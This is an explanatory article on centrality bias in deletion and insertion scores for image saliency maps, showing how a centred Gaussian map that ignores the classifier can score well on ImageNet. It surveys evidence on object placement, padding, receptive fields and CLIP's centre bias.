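# Centrality bias in saliency evaluation: how image-centred masks score on deletion and insertion tests

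## Saliency maps and the deletion and insertion scores

An image classifier is a function, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of an image and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. A final step, the softmax, turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. For a photograph of a fish tank, the output might be 0.83 for "goldfish", 0.05 for some other fish and very little for everything else. A saliency map is meant to show which parts of the image mattered, which the probabilities do not. It is a grid of numbers, one per pixel or patch, that ranks the parts of the image by their claimed importance to one of the classifier's outputs. People usually view it as a heatmap laid over the image.

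An attribution method computes such a map from a classifier and an image. There are many attribution methods, and they work in quite different ways. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) starts from the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, which are small grids that record where in the image the layer detected some pattern. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get that map's weight, adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative values to zero. The resulting map is coarse, 14 × 14 cells for the VGG network, so it has to be enlarged to the size of the image.

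Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed integrated gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method fades the image in from a reference image, normally black, and adds up the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to each pixel along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's total by the pixel's difference from the reference to get that pixel's attribution. The attributions sum to the difference between the classifier's output on the image and its output on the reference.

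*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) computes a saliency map using only the network's inputs and outputs. It dims the image with thousands of random masks (4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50), records the class probability for each masked copy, and averages the masks, weighted by those probabilities. A pixel gets a high value if the probability tended to be high when the pixel was visible.

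Different saliency methods give different maps for the same prediction. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) note in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* that nobody has a correct map to compare them with, which is why researchers are interested in a score.

### Deletion and insertion, step by step

A deletion test damages the image where the saliency map is high and measures how much the classifier's score falls. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) overwrote squares of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, most relevant first, and averaged the fall in score over the steps and the images. They stopped after 100 squares, about 16% of the picture, and compared the result with overwriting squares in a random order.

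Petsiuk and colleagues carried the removal through to the last pixel and added a second test that runs the other way. The deletion score comes from these steps:

1. Compute the saliency map for the class in question and sort the pixels from the highest value to the lowest.
2. Run the classifier on the intact image and record the class probability, h₀.
3. Set the next batch of pixels in the order to zero, run the classifier again and record the new probability.
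4. Repeat step 3 until no original pixels remain. This gives the probabilities h₀, h₁, …, hₙ.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

A good map should make the probability collapse early, so lower is better. For the insertion score:

1. Sort the pixels in the same way.
2. Blur the whole image heavily and record the class probability, h₀.
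3. Restore the next batch of pixels to their original values and record the new probability.
4. Repeat step 3 until the image is complete.
5. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels restored and take the area under the curve.

Here the probability should climb early, so higher is better. With batches of equal size and the trapezoidal rule for the area, one formula serves for both:

score = (1/n) × Σ (hᵢ₋₁ + hᵢ)/2, summed over i = 1, …, n

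An ImageNet picture at the usual 224 × 224 resolution has 50,176 pixels. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) divided these into 224 steps of 224 pixels each.

Suppose an image has four patches and the classifier gives the intact image 0.90. Removing the patches from most to least salient lowers the output to 0.30, 0.10, 0.05 and finally 0, so the deletion score, which is the area under this curve, is 0.225. Reversing only the order of removal gives outputs of 0.88, 0.80, 0.60 and 0, and a deletion score of about 0.68.

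A saliency map affects the deletion and insertion scores only through the order in which it ranks the pixels. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) restates the insertion score as a weighted average of the class score over partly restored images, where neither the blurred starting image nor the number of pixels restored at each step depends on the explanation. Squaring a positive map or stretching its colour scale therefore leaves both scores unchanged.

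Both tests need a value to replace removed pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used a blurred image for insertion and a constant value for deletion. They chose blur for insertion because restoring pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval region on a flat background for a balloon. A blurred canvas has fewer sharp edges, and it also raised every method's insertion score. They found blur too weak for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. Other researchers use the dataset's mean colour or random noise. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed on handwritten digits that the choice can change which method scores best.

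The two tests are more closely related than they look. Restoring the k most relevant of D pixels produces the same image as removing the D − k least relevant ones, provided that the replacement value is the same. From this Gevaert and colleagues obtain an identity for tests that run over all the pixels:

insertion, most relevant first = deletion, least relevant first

In the toy case, inserting the most salient patch first gives 0, 0.60, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90. This is the second deletion sequence in reverse, so the area is again 0.68. (The equality is exact with the trapezoidal rule. The plain sums in Gevaert and colleagues' definitions differ at the end points, since one includes the intact image and the other the empty one, but for probabilities the difference is at most 1/D.) The original pair of scores breaks the condition by using zeros for one test and blur for the other, and Gevaert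 and colleagues mask at most 15% of the pixels in their experiments, so the identity rarely holds exactly in published numbers. It still helps in interpreting them. A low deletion score means that the classifier depends heavily on the top-ranked pixels, and a high insertion score means that it depends little on the bottom-ranked ones.

The names of these scores vary more between papers than the procedures do. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), the "deletion score" comes from removing the *least* relevant pixels first, and higher values are better, so by the identity it is related to insertion. Covert and colleagues plot the classifier's loss instead of its probability, so in their tables a good insertion score is low and a good deletion score is high. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports a single number, the insertion area minus the deletion area. In *Sanity Checks for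 Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found little consistency in how papers calculate such metrics and showed that the inconsistencies can change the results significantly. Anyone comparing a score across two papers should first check the order of removal, the replacement value and the quantity on the vertical axis.

### Faithfulness and localisation

Before 2018, researchers commonly graded saliency maps by comparing them with human annotations. The pointing game, for example, counts a hit when the map's highest point falls inside the annotator's box round the object. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the part of the Grad-CAM map above 15% of its maximum, drew a box round the largest connected piece, and measured the error against the human box. Both are localisation tests, which measure whether the map covers the labelled object.

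Faithfulness, unlike localisation, is the degree to which a map reflects what the classifier used. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) sets a strict standard, under which an explanation should identify all the regions that substantially influence the output, and no others. A map can meet this standard and fail at localisation. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a faithful map will highlight the road, and a box test will mark it down. A map can also localise well without being faithful. Samek and colleagues show a handwritten 3 with a heatmap that covers the whole digit. The heatmap localises the digit perfectly but does not show which strokes separate a 3 from an 8 or a 9.

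The deletion and insertion scores need no annotated boxes or human judges, so a researcher can compute them on any set of images that a classifier accepts. Petsiuk and colleagues called them "causal metrics", reasoning that removing the cause of a decision should change the decision. Covert and colleagues trace this kind of reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which a circumstance is part of the cause if removing it changes the outcome. The argument is roughly right when a single region is removed from a single image. It gives weaker support to the claim that a saliency map found the cause, because the score depends on a whole sequence of removals and the map supplies only their order.

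In 2017, before the deletion and insertion scores existed in their present form, Sundararajan and colleagues considered pixel removal as a test and rejected it. They argued that an altered picture looks unlike anything in the training data, and that the output may drop for that reason alone. They reported that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate three possible faults: an artefact of the altered image, a misbehaving classifier and a misbehaving attribution method. They turned to axioms instead.

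Most of the field kept using the deletion and insertion scores. *Learn to Rank* (2026) compares attribution methods on ImageNet with both scores, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred replacement, and *Saliency-R1* (2026) applies the tests to models that answer in text about images. The differences between methods can be small. In the original ResNet-50 results, all four methods scored between 0.108 and 0.142 on deletion and between 0.662 and 0.727 on insertion, with RISE best on both. An advantage of a few hundredths unrelated to the classifier would be enough to change that ranking. The comparison also had no control map, meaning one made without the information that a good explanation needs.

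### A map that ignores the classifier

The control map of interest here is very simple. Put the highest value at the centre of the image and let it fall off with distance:

C(p) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where p is a pixel, d is its distance from the image centre and σ sets the width of the bump. This is a central map. Stassin and colleagues included one, a centred two-dimensional Gaussian, among three "dummy" maps that they scored next to nine real methods. The other two were random noise and the output of an edge detector.

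Since only the order of the pixels counts, σ has no effect on the deletion or insertion score. Every value of σ sorts the pixels by distance from the centre, so deletion removes a growing disc from the middle of the picture and insertion restores one. Any other formula that decreases with distance would give the same scores. In practice, if σ is a single pixel wide, single-precision arithmetic rounds the map to zero beyond about fourteen pixels from the centre, and the order of the remaining pixels then depends on the sorting routine.

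Gevaert and colleagues define an attribution method as a function of the classifier, the image and the class. The formula for the central map, C, contains none of these. If a photograph shows a cat on one side and a dog on the other, the central map is the same for "cat" and "dog". It also stays the same if the classifier is replaced by one that disagrees with it about the photograph, or by an untrained one with random weights. If the classifier did rely on the middle of a particular image, the central map would rank the pixels well, but it would have ranked them identically had the classifier relied on a corner, so it cannot show which region the classifier used. At best, it describes a whole collection of images, in which the evidence tends to lie near the middle. Samek and colleagues similarly distinguish the average features of a category from the explanation of one image. Wheels may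 be typical of bicycles, but if something hides them in a picture, they cannot be why the classifier answered "bicycle".

Some axioms rule out the central map C where measurements do not. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, which requires attributions to add up to the change in the classifier's output, and a map with a fixed total cannot meet that requirement for every image. C also gives positive values to pixels that a classifier ignores, which breaks another of Sundararajan and colleagues' conditions. But C satisfies the two axioms that they call fundamental. The first requires a non-zero attribution wherever changing a single feature changes the prediction, which C meets because it is positive everywhere. C also meets the second, which requires identical maps for any two networks that compute the same function, because it is the same for all networks.

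Deletion and insertion should do better because they run the classifier. Stassin and colleagues expected any sound faithfulness metric to rank all three of their dummy maps near the bottom, but none of the metrics they tried did so consistently across their classifiers and datasets. The central map is a particular concern because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle. A benchmark built on such pictures may have a centrality bias, meaning that central maps score higher whether or not they depend on the classifier. If so, a good deletion or insertion score would not be enough to show that a map depends on the classifier.

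## Why images and networks favour the centre

The middle of an image can matter to a classifier for two unrelated reasons. Photographs usually have the labelled object in the middle, so any competent classifier will use evidence from there. The network itself may also respond more strongly to an object in the middle than to the same object at the edge. Published measurements support both reasons, but they support the first much better.

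### Where the subject sits

Szabó and Horváth (2023), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, link photographers' habit of centring the subject to eyesight. The retina has one small area of sharp vision, so people turn their eyes to centre whatever interests them, and they also find pictures composed that way more pleasing. Selection probably adds to this bias, although its effect is harder to measure than the positions of objects in the images. Someone building a classification dataset wants pictures that a single label describes, and is likely to reject a picture whose subject is tiny or half out of the frame.

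Szabó and Horváth measured where objects appear in MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes in which annotators drew a box round each object. They made two kinds of heatmap. One counts how often the centre of a box falls at each position in the picture, and the other counts how often a box covers that position. In both, the counts are highest in the middle and fall towards the edges. MS-COCO scenes often contain several objects, which cannot all be in the middle, so the pattern is probably stronger in datasets with one subject per picture.

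Geometry explains part of the peak in the coverage heatmap, whatever the photographer intended. If an object's box is at least half as wide and half as high as the picture, it covers the midpoint wherever it lies inside the frame, but it covers a given corner only if it is pushed right into that corner.

ImageNet also has boxes for its validation images, and Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, used them to give each class a Center Score:

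C_c = (1/M) × (1/N) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − ‖Iᵢ − Oᵢⱼ‖∞)

Here M is the number of images in class c, N is the number of labelled objects in an image, Iᵢ is the centre of image i, Oᵢⱼ is the centre of the box round object j in that image, and ‖·‖∞ is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. If positions are fractions of the image's width and height, an object centred at (0.60, 0.45) is 0.10 from the middle horizontally and 0.05 vertically, so it contributes 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. The score is 1 when every box is centred and cannot fall below 0.5. Box centres scattered evenly over the image would average about 0.67.

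Fatima and colleagues plotted the Center Scores of ImageNet's 1,000 classes as a histogram and found most classes "highly centered". "Toyshop" has the highest score and "volleyball" the lowest. The individual box centres clustered around the middle, with some spread along the horizontal and vertical axes and very few in the corners. The size score, which is the average share of the picture that a box covers, was about one half.

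The two scores are not independent. A square box that covers half the picture has sides 0.71 times as long as the frame's, so its centre can be at most 0.15 from the middle. It contributes at least 0.85 to the Center Score wherever it lies, and about 0.90 on average if placed at random. ImageNet's high scores therefore reflect large objects as well as careful framing. The reason doesn't matter for a central map, because the middle of the picture usually falls on the object in either case.

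Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested for centre bias without bounding boxes in *ImageNet-Hard*. They divided each picture into a 3 × 3 grid, took crops centred on each cell at up to 36 levels of zoom, and counted a cell as successful if the classifier classified at least one of its crops correctly. The central cell had the highest success rate in all six datasets. With a ResNet-50, the gap between the central cell and the worst cell was about 25 points on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that mislead ImageNet classifiers, and about 23 points on ObjectNet, a set of objects in varied poses and settings. The gap was 1 to 5 points on ImageNet and the remaining datasets.

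The small gap on ImageNet can be reconciled with the box positions because the test is lenient. A crop centred on a corner cell is 224 pixels wide. It contains the entire picture at the widest zooms, where a square picture shrinks to 134 pixels or less, and it still contains the midpoint at a zoom of 224 pixels. A classifier can therefore succeed at a corner cell by recognising an object in the middle. The large gaps on the other two datasets are easier to interpret. Enlarging the ImageNet-A pictures and cropping to the centre raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from well under 1% to 14.58%, so many of those pictures have a recognisable object in the middle that is too small at the normal scale. For ObjectNet, Taesiri and colleagues attribute the gap to the tall, narrow format of the smartphone pictures.

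### What the crop removes

Before a picture reaches an ImageNet classifier, standard software resizes it so that the shorter side is 256 pixels and keeps the central 224 × 224 square. Taesiri and colleagues trace the practice back to AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning the usual approach to the task, and note that it exploits the centring of ImageNet's subjects. If r is the ratio of the longer side to the shorter, the share of the picture that the crop discards is

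1 − 224² / (256² × r) = 1 − 0.766/r

| Shape of the original picture | Share of the area discarded |
|---|---|
| Square | 23.4% |
| 4:3 | 42.6% |
| 3:2 | 49.0% |
| 16:9 | 56.9% |

Cropping removes about half the area of an ordinary 3:2 photograph before the classifier runs. A deletion or insertion test uses only the remaining square, so anything cropped out cannot affect the score.

Cropping alone does not make the evidence more central within the cropped square, because evidence spread evenly over the full picture would also be spread evenly over the crop. An object that survives the crop is slightly further out relative to the size of the frame. For example, an object 30 pixels from the middle is 23% of the way to the edge of a 256-pixel frame and 27% of the way to the edge of a 224-pixel one.

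The crop also helps a central map less directly, by making the subject larger relative to the frame. An object wholly inside the crop of a 4:3 photograph fills 1.74 times as large a share of the picture after cropping, and larger objects cover the midpoint more reliably. The crop also cuts off some off-centre subjects. The classifier will often get those pictures wrong, and a study that scores saliency maps only on correctly classified images will then leave them out.

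### Objects pasted into a corner

Boxes show where the object is, but not whether the classifier would do worse if the object were elsewhere. Fatima and colleagues tested this with composite pictures. They cut the object out of an ImageNet picture along its box and used an inpainting model to fill the hole with plausible background. Then they shrank the object to one of three sizes and pasted it in the centre or top right corner of either its own background or one from another picture. *SI-Score* (2021) had already varied the location, size and rotation of pasted objects. Fatima and colleagues mainly add control over the background.

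These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 that scores 80.2% on the unaltered pictures:

| Object size (share of the picture) | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 (6%) | 45.8 | 36.7 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| 84 × 84 (14%) | 62.2 | 56.8 | 23.4 | 24.2 |
| 112 × 112 (25%) | 72.4 | 70.2 | 55.9 | 55.6 |

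When the object is on its own background, moving it to the corner lowers the score by 9 points at the smallest size and 2 at the largest. Shrinking it from the largest size to the smallest lowers the score by 27 points even if it stays in the centre. On another picture's background, position hardly matters at the two larger sizes. Size clearly matters more than position, and Fatima and colleagues found the same for the other networks they tried, though those networks varied in how much position mattered. With an 84-pixel object on another picture's background, moving it to the corner lowered the score by 9 points for the transformer-based Hiera and 15 for MViTv2.

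Training affects the size of the gap between centre and corner scores. Fatima and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50, one trained without augmentation and one with a modern recipe that distorts, erases and blends training pictures. With a 112-pixel object on another background, the plain version scored 46.6% in both the centre and the corner. The version with the modern recipe scored 45.1% in the centre and 36.4% in the corner, although it was the better classifier on ordinary pictures. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of pictures from every combination of size, position and background, a ResNet-50 scored 54.6% in the centre and 54.5% in the corner on the hardest size. The preference for the centre is therefore largely learned, since fine-tuning can remove it without any change to the architecture.

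Fatima and colleagues also removed the objects from images and gave a classifier only the filled-in backgrounds. It still recognised some classes, and it tended to do better on those whose objects are normally small and off-centre. The correlation was weak, and it was strongest when they multiplied the Center Score by the size score. This suggests that the classifier relies more on the surroundings when the object is not large and central, in which case the object's position is a poor guide to where the evidence is.

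### Paths through a convolutional network

Many of the classifiers in deletion and insertion studies are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer computes each output value from a small window, typically 3 × 3 values, that slides over its input. With several layers, each output unit depends on a larger patch of the image, called its receptive field. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that pixels in the middle of this patch influence the unit much more than those near its edge.

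The explanation is a matter of counting. Take a single row of pixels, windows three pixels wide and weights that all equal one. The number of paths from each pixel to one output unit is then:

- after one layer: 1, 1, 1
- after two layers: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1
- after three layers: 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

In two dimensions the counts multiply. After three layers, the central pixel of the 7 × 7 field reaches the unit by 7 × 7 = 49 paths, and a corner pixel by one. A path amounts to a series of steps, one per layer, each going left, right or straight on. Many more series of steps end near the starting point than far away from it, and for a large number of layers the counts approach a bell curve. For n layers with windows k pixels wide, its standard deviation is

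√(n(k² − 1)/12)

With 24 layers of 3 × 3 windows, the receptive field is 49 pixels wide, but the influence of its pixels follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of only 4 pixels. The field's width grows in proportion to the number of layers, n, while the standard deviation grows in proportion to √n, so the influential part is a smaller fraction of the field in deeper networks. Luo and colleagues call this part the effective receptive field.

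Real weights are not all equal to one, so Luo and colleagues measured influence by the gradient of the unit with respect to each pixel. With random weights, the gradient averages zero everywhere, but its variance has the same bell shape, so the pattern is present before training. Training widens it. In a network for labelling street scenes, the effective receptive field grew from about 100 pixels across to almost 150 during training, while the theoretical field was 505 pixels across.

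Luo and colleagues measured the bell curve for one output unit, in the centre of the output grid. A unit near the left edge of the grid has its own bell near the left edge of the image. ResNet-50, like many classifiers, averages over all the units in its final grid before it chooses a class, and the sum of many evenly spaced bells is flat except close to the borders of the image. The bell curve of a single unit therefore does not mean that a convolutional classifier must favour the middle of the image.

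### Zero padding at the borders

A 3 × 3 window centred on an edge pixel would hang over the edge of the grid. Most networks therefore add a border of zeros at each layer (zero padding), which also keeps the grid the same size. Without the zeros, a corner pixel falls inside only one position of the window, while an interior pixel falls inside nine. Zero padding raises the corner's count to four. In *Are Convolutional Networks Inherently Foveated?*, Alsallakh, Miglani and colleagues found that the shortfall grows with each layer, because the paths from a corner pixel keep running into the border. Under zero padding, a corner pixel has 4 of the 9 paths that an interior pixel has after one layer (44%), 25 of 81 after two (31%) and 169 of 729 after three (23%).

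The affected margin can be wide. Each layer with a 3 × 3 window adds one cell of its own grid to the margin, and a cell in a late layer corresponds to many pixels of the image because the network has shrunk the grid several times by then. For ResNet-50, Alsallakh and colleagues calculate:

4 × (3 + 2 × (3 + 2 × (5 + 2 × 2))) = 180 pixels

The centre of a 224 × 224 image is only 112 pixels from the border, so no pixel has the full number of paths through the network, and the number varies across the whole image. Alsallakh and colleagues still call the effect of zero padding mild compared with no padding.

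Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, mapped the path counts for the whole final layer, which is closer to what matters for a classifier than Luo and colleagues' single unit. With a large enough image, VGG-19 has a flat plateau in the middle and lower counts at the rim. They also found that the peak can be off-centre. A 224 × 224 input does not divide evenly in a ResNet, so at each of five downsampling steps the windows cover the padding zeros on the top and left sides only. The same happens with a 256 × 256 input, and the counts are skewed towards the top left. VGG networks avoid the problem at 224 pixels.

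A path count treats all weights as equal, so it shows a tendency in the architecture but doesn't establish how a trained network behaves. In *Mind the Pad*, padding most clearly harms the detection of small objects. A traffic-light detector gave a plainly visible light a score of only 7% when the light fell in a band affected by padding. Alsallakh and colleagues expect less harm in ImageNet classification because the objects are mostly away from the edges.

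Szabó and Horváth tested classifiers on 100 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of ten classes, after shifting each picture until its object touched the border. Pixels that left the frame on one side re-entered on the other. The networks they compared included some retrained on randomly shifted pictures and some that used circular padding, which pads the grid with values from its opposite side instead of zeros.

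| Network | Training pictures | Padding | Accuracy on the ImageNet test set | Accuracy on the 100 shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | original | zeros | 70.8% | 7% |
| VGG-16 | shifted | zeros | 66.4% | 62% |
| VGG-16 | original | circular | 70.6% | 66% |
| ResNet-50 | original | zeros | 72.1% | 5% |
| ResNet-50 | shifted | zeros | 66.8% | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | original | circular | 71.8% | 65% |

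Either change removes most of the loss, so the problem seems to require both zeros at the border and training pictures that rarely have an object there. A smaller experiment supports this. Szabó and Horváth trained networks to find and label handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. When the training digits were always in the central part of the picture, the loss (the error that training minimises) was more than 16,000 times higher on digits near the edge. Training on digits near the edge and testing on digits in the centre less than doubled the loss.

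A fall from 72% to 5% is very hard to reconcile with the 2 to 9 points that a ResNet-50 lost in Fatima and colleagues' corner test on matching backgrounds. The corner test used 50 pictures per ImageNet class in every condition and compared the same objects in both positions. Szabó and Horváth used 100 hand-shifted pictures in all, and their two columns come from different sets of pictures. Their wrap-around shift also leaves a seam across the picture, although they report that smaller shifts, which leave a seam too, changed the predictions only slightly. The smaller estimate seems the better guide to how an ordinary ImageNet classifier behaves, and the larger one to how badly a classifier can do at the very border.

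### Centre bias in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from pairs of images and captions to turn both into vectors, so that an image's vector lies close to that of a fitting description. It classifies a picture by comparing the picture's vector with those of several candidate descriptions. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) reported that CLIP and its descendants favour the centre, which they measured in two ways.

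The more natural test used 418 photographs from the existing WhatsUp dataset, each showing a small object on, under or beside a table or chair. The 105 pictures with the object on top of the furniture counted as central, and the other 313 as off-centre. The model had to choose between four descriptions: the small object alone, the furniture alone, both together (the correct answer), and an unrelated distractor. All 17 models did worse on the off-centre pictures, by between 17.5 points for OpenAI's larger CLIP model (94.2% against 76.7%) and 56 points for a version of EVA02 (89.5% against 33.5%). Eight models scored below the 25% expected from guessing on the off-centre pictures, so they must have been systematically biased towards a wrong answer.

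A cup under a chair differs from a cup on a chair in more than position, since it may be darker or partly hidden. Chew and colleagues therefore also built synthetic pictures, called GRID, which place a small image from a standard dataset on a textured background, either in the central cell of a grid or in the outer ring. The object and its size stay the same. On a 7 × 7 grid with the smallest objects, four CLIP models averaged 25.5% accuracy in the centre and 22.1% in the outer ring, a gap of 3.4 points. The same models had an average gap of about 36 points on WhatsUp. Accuracy on GRID was low, which leaves less room for a gap, but the loss was also smaller as a proportion of central accuracy, at 14% on GRID and 47% on WhatsUp. Most of the WhatsUp gap therefore probably comes from something other than position alone.

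Chew and colleagues attribute centre bias to the last stage of the network. Many CLIP models cut the image into patches and compute a vector for each. An additional vector, the class token, collects information from the patches through attention, a set of weights that determines how much each patch contributes. Its final state represents the whole image. In the examples Chew and colleagues show, the class token gives most of its attention to a table in the middle, while the vectors of other patches still attend to a bottle and a socket further out. They also broke the image's vector down into a weighted list of words. "Dog" and "puppy" were among the top words when a dog was in the centre of the picture, but disappeared when the dog was at the side. On this account, the network detects the off-centre object but loses it when pooling the patches into one vector. The examples fit this account,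 but the central object in them is also the larger one. Chew and colleagues also found centre bias in models without a class token, so the token cannot be the whole explanation.

They tried two remedies, neither of which needs retraining. In the first, an object detector finds the objects and software draws red boxes round them before the picture goes to CLIP. This raised off-centre accuracy on WhatsUp by 7.9 points on average, though it often lowered accuracy on central objects. The other remedy changes the class token's attention in the final layer. It sets the weight that the token gives to itself to zero and scales up the weights of the patches until they add up to one:

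new weight of patch j = A₀ⱼ / (A₀₁ + A₀₂ + … + A₀ₙ)

where A₀ⱼ is the class token's original weight on patch j. Across four models this raised off-centre accuracy on WhatsUp by 8.9 points. It did not move attention from the centre to the edge, and could not have, because it multiplies the weight of every patch by the same factor. GRID shows this clearly. The redistribution raised accuracy slightly in both positions and left the gap where it was, at 3.43 points instead of 3.45. The red boxes widened the gap to 4.80. The remedies do help CLIP to name a second object, but on the test that isolates position they achieve nothing.

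### The average and the single image

One could object that if classifiers usually do depend on the middle of the image, a central map partly describes what they use, and giving it some credit in a benchmark is not a mistake.

The mean importance map is the average, over a dataset, of how much each location actually matters to the classifier. For ImageNet it very likely peaks near the centre, because of where the objects are and what padding does at the borders. A central map approximates it, so it is a sensible choice for someone who has to use one map for every image. An attribution method is therefore not at fault merely because its maps are central on average, since a perfect method's maps, averaged over ImageNet, would be central too.

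An explanation of one decision requires more than the average. The importance of location p in image x can be written as

g(x, p) = m(p) + r(x, p)

where m is the mean importance map and r is what is particular to the image. By definition, r averages zero over the dataset. The central map approximates m and contains nothing of r. Suppose that a classifier recognises a kind of fish in 100 photographs, and that in 90 of them it relies on the fish in the middle and in the other 10 on a watermark in the corner. The central map is right about 90 of the photographs, but it cannot pick out the 10 that an auditor would want to know about.

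To the extent that the peak in m comes from photographers centring their subjects, it reflects the dataset as much as the classifier, and m would change if the same network were run on pictures with scattered subjects. Only the part that comes from padding, pooling or learned biases is a property of the network. In tests that held the object and its size fixed, that part usually accounted for a loss of a few points of accuracy, although some networks lost considerably more.

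The two terms can be tested separately because they lead to different predictions. On average, a map that contains only m should fit other images in the dataset as well as its own, while a map that captures some of r should fit its own image better. Moving the evidence to a corner also moves the importance there, but a central map stays where it is.

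## How a central map earns its score

A central map scores above chance on deletion and insertion if locations near the middle matter more on average than those near the edge. This can be worked out exactly for a simple enough classifier.

### The additive case

Suppose an image is divided into N locations, and location i adds a fixed amount w_i to the classifier's output whenever it is visible. The w_i sum to 1, so the output is 1 for the intact image and 0 for a blank one. A saliency map gives each location a rank r_i, from 1 for the most salient to N for the least.

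An insertion test restores location i at step r_i. The location then stays visible until step N, which makes N − r_i + 1 steps out of N. Averaging the output over steps 1 to N gives

insertion = Σ w_i (N − r_i + 1)/N

A deletion test removes location i at step r_i, so the location contributes to the r_i − 1 steps before that:

deletion = Σ w_i (r_i − 1)/N = 1 − insertion

(These averages leave out the starting image. The trapezoidal rule lowers every map's insertion score by 1/(2N) and raises every deletion score by the same amount, so it changes no comparison between maps.)

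For a single image, the best map sorts the locations by w_i. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, derive this for additive functions in general and show that a random order does no better on average than a straight line from the first output to the last. In the notation used here, a random order has an expected insertion score of (N + 1)/(2N), which is just over one half when N is large.

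Now take the average over a dataset. A fixed map has the same ranks for every image, so only the w_i vary, and the average score is

mean insertion = Σ m_i (N − r_i + 1)/N

where m_i is the average of w_i over the images. The m_i make up the mean importance map, and nothing else about the images affects the score. If a fixed map ranks a location above another with a larger m_i, swapping the two raises the score. The best fixed map therefore sorts the locations by mean importance. Where mean importance peaks in the middle and falls off towards the edges, as it very likely does on ImageNet because of where the objects are, the best fixed map is a central one. It need not be perfectly round. But if mean importance is the same everywhere, every fixed map scores exactly what a random order scores, and being central earns nothing.

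The same algebra covers attribution methods, whose ranks change from image to image. Their average gain over a random order has two parts:

gain = (1/N) Σ m_i ((N + 1)/2 − r̄_i) − (1/N) Σ cov(w_i, r_i)

Here r̄_i is the average rank the method gives location i, and the covariance is taken over the images. A method gains from the first part when the locations it ranks highly on average are also the ones that matter most on average. It gains from the second when it ranks a location higher in the images where that location matters more than usual. A central map's ranks are the same in every image, so its covariance term is zero and all of its gain comes from the first part. A published score is the sum of both parts, so it doesn't show how much of a method's gain came from each.

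### An illustration with nine patches

The following numbers are invented to show how large the effect can be. Nine patches form a 3 × 3 grid, and each image has all its evidence in a single patch. The probability that a given patch holds the evidence is:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The central map gives the centre rank 1, the side patches ranks 2 to 5 and the corners ranks 6 to 9. The average rank of the patch with the evidence is

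0.36 × 1 + 0.10 × (2 + 3 + 4 + 5) + 0.06 × (6 + 7 + 8 + 9) = 3.56

and the average insertion score is (10 − 3.56)/9, or about 0.716.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect (evidence always ranked first) | 1 | 0 |
| Central | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| Random order | 0.556 | 0.444 |

The central map scores 36% of the way from a random order to a perfect map, although it contains no information about any particular image.

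Compare it with an attribution method that finds the right patch in a share p of the images and orders the patches at random in the rest. That method averages 0.556 + 0.444p, so it beats the central map only if p exceeds 0.36. (The threshold equals the probability of the centre patch by coincidence, because the amounts that the side patches gain and the corners lose happen to cancel out.)

A random order also puts the right patch first one time in nine. At the threshold, the method therefore ranks the evidence first in 43% of the images, compared with only 36% for the central map. Their scores are still equal because the central map, when wrong, tends to put the evidence early, whereas a random order is as likely to put it last as anywhere else.

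A method can score higher by using the central order, even if it finds the evidence no more often. Suppose it finds the right patch in 20% of the images, wherever the patch is. If it uses a random order in the other 80%, it scores 0.644, well below the central map. If it uses the central order in those images instead, it scores 0.772, above the central map.

### Saturation and interaction

Real classifiers are not additive. A probability cannot exceed one, so once a classifier is confident, further evidence hardly changes its output. For a single image, however, Hama and colleagues show that the best order for an additive model is still the best after any increasing function is applied to its output, as in logistic regression. A softmax over many classes fits this description only roughly, since removing a patch also changes the scores of the other classes.

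Saturation changes which fixed map is best over a whole dataset. Suppose each image has three patches and any visible evidence raises the probability to 1. In 60% of the images, patches A and B each hold half of the evidence, and in the other 40% patch C holds all of it. The mean importances of A, B and C are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the additive rule would start with C. Restoring the patches in the order C, A, B gives an average insertion score of 0.80, but the order A, C, B gives 0.87, because A alone is enough in more of the images. B should come last because it adds nothing once A is visible.

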